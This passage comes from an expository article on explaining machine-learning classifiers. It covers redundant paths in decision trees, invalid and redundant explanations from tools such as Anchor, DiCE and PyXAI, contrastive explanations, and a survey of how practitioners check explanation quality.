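Redundancy varied widely between datasets. In the Interpretable AI tree for a dataset about cars, 86% of the paths were redundant, and they covered 89% of the possible inputs. The tree for a dataset of handwritten digits had no redundant paths. The shares of possible inputs weight every combination of values equally, so the share of real people who would get a redundant explanation could be higher or lower.

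Making a tree as small as possible doesn't eliminate redundant paths either. Izza and colleagues examined published trees that other researchers had optimised for both accuracy and size, and found that 55% to 75% of the paths were redundant. In one of these trees, which classifies tic-tac-toe positions, a path tests five squares, but x's in both the top-right and bottom-right squares are enough to guarantee the class. All 24 example trees they list from textbooks and other papers also have at least one redundant path.

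In deep trees the surplus can be much larger. One path in a tree for thyroid data has 40 tests, but its correct explanations contain only five or six features. Izza and colleagues conclude from such cases that the unneeded features can outnumber the needed ones by more than seven to one, but they seem to have counted tests as features. ITI can test one feature several times along a path, so 40 tests may involve far fewer than 40 features.

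They argue that if interpretability means short explanations, we shouldn't regard decision trees as interpretable. That seems too harsh, since removing the redundancy from a whole Interpretable AI tree took an average of 0.06 seconds, compared with 70 seconds to train one. A tree that needs such a quick correction is still much easier to explain than a large forest.

Both studies used lending data, and their results show that rates of invalid and redundant explanations can differ widely. Of Anchor's explanations, 3% were invalid and almost none were redundant. None of the paths in the Interpretable AI tree were invalid, but 73% were redundant. The percentages are not directly comparable, because the classifiers differ and Anchor's figures count applicants while the tree's count paths. Still, an auditor would have preferred the tree's paths if they tested only validity, and Anchor if they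 tested only for surplus features.

### What carries over to contrastive explanations

By the duality, every counterexample to an abductive explanation is also a witness for the set of features the explanation left out. The toad differs from the pit viper in its name, legs and tail, and in whether it is a predator and whether it is venomous, so these five features form a valid answer to "why is the viper not in another class?" The answer is redundant, because changing only the tail and the venom gives "amphibian". Ignatiev and colleagues refuted one of Anchor's explanations almost 10,000 times, and each time they also found a valid contrastive explanation.

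Their error rates don't carry over to contrastive explanations. A valid contrastive explanation needs only one input that gets a different class, which sampling can find, but sampling can't prove a claim about all inputs. We should therefore expect sampling tools to make more validity errors when they answer "why?" and more minimality errors when they answer "why not?". DiCE fits this pattern, since its points nearly always changed the class but often included an unnecessary change.

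Explainers that use a solver can go wrong for reasons other than too little sampling. PyXAI's invalid contrastive explanations, for example, seem to have come from impossible combinations of threshold conditions.

For a single decision tree, an explainer can avoid both errors without sampling or a solver. Izza and colleagues' method lists, for each path to another class, the features on which the input fails that path's tests. Every list is valid, because changing those features sends the input down that path. The correct explanations are the lists that contain no other list.

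Suppose a user skips a long text by a known author that starts a new thread. The path "short, new thread" gives {length}. The path "short, follow-up, known author" gives {length, thread}, which is redundant because {length} is enough. An explainer that stopped at the first path might return the redundant list, so it has to compare the lists before returning one.

Izza and colleagues also claim, apparently mistakenly, that contrastive explanations, unlike abductive ones, cannot be arbitrarily smaller than a path. At the bank that accepts ten kinds of collateral, an applicant who has only one kind would be refused without it, so that one feature is a correct contrastive explanation, but the path to a refusal includes all ten. They do establish that each contrastive explanation comes from a single path, so a tree can't have more of them than it has paths.

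### How people check explanations in practice

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that involved explanations. Eighteen (41.9%) reported that they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation.

Nine of the 43 had used only models that people can read directly. The other 34 had used methods that explain a model after training, and they gave these answers about how they had checked that the explanations were correct. Each person could choose more than one:

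| Answer | Respondents, of 34 |
|---|---|
| Compared the explanations with expert knowledge | 15 (44.1%) |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 13 (38.2%) |
| Used a quantitative metric | 12 (35.3%) |
| Did not check, but expected them to be correct | 5 (14.7%) |
| Ran a user study | 4 (11.8%) |
| Did not check and was not sure | 3 (8.8%) |

Expert knowledge is the most common check on explanations, but it is a poor test of their validity. An expert can judge whether a reason makes sense in the world, but not whether the classifier depends on it. A zoologist might accept a lack of hair as part of the reason for classifying a viper as a reptile, even though the model in the example never tests for hair. If a classifier has learned something false, a correct explanation of its decision should look wrong to an expert.

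The 12 people who used a metric may have measured validity, minimality or something else. The answer options don't distinguish between these, so we can't tell whether anyone checked both validity and minimality.

Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that the nine who used only readable models did not have to check whether an explanation reflected the model, because it does so by construction. For a decision tree, this ensures that the explanation is valid but not that it is minimal, because paths can be redundant.

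With only 43 respondents, the survey can't give precise figures. Even if they were a random sample, the true share who don't know how to check an explanation could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 57%. About two-thirds of them worked in universities, and the researchers warn that people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond. That could partly explain why 26 of the 34 said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly.

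Ease of use seems to influence the choice of method more than evidence of quality does. Of the 34, 18 chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and 10 because it had rigorous research behind it.

Researchers who publish new methods often don't define what they are testing either. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer questions about 617 papers on explainability from three major machine-learning conferences. About 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation matches what the explained model does, but only 11% claimed to give a formal definition of explainability or interpretability. These figures are rough because the language model agreed with Moshkovitz and colleagues on only 22 of the 25 answers they checked by hand.

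Moshkovitz and colleagues single out counterfactual explanations as having a precise, testable objective. Nine of the 34 respondents had used them and could have checked whether each one was valid by running the classifier once.
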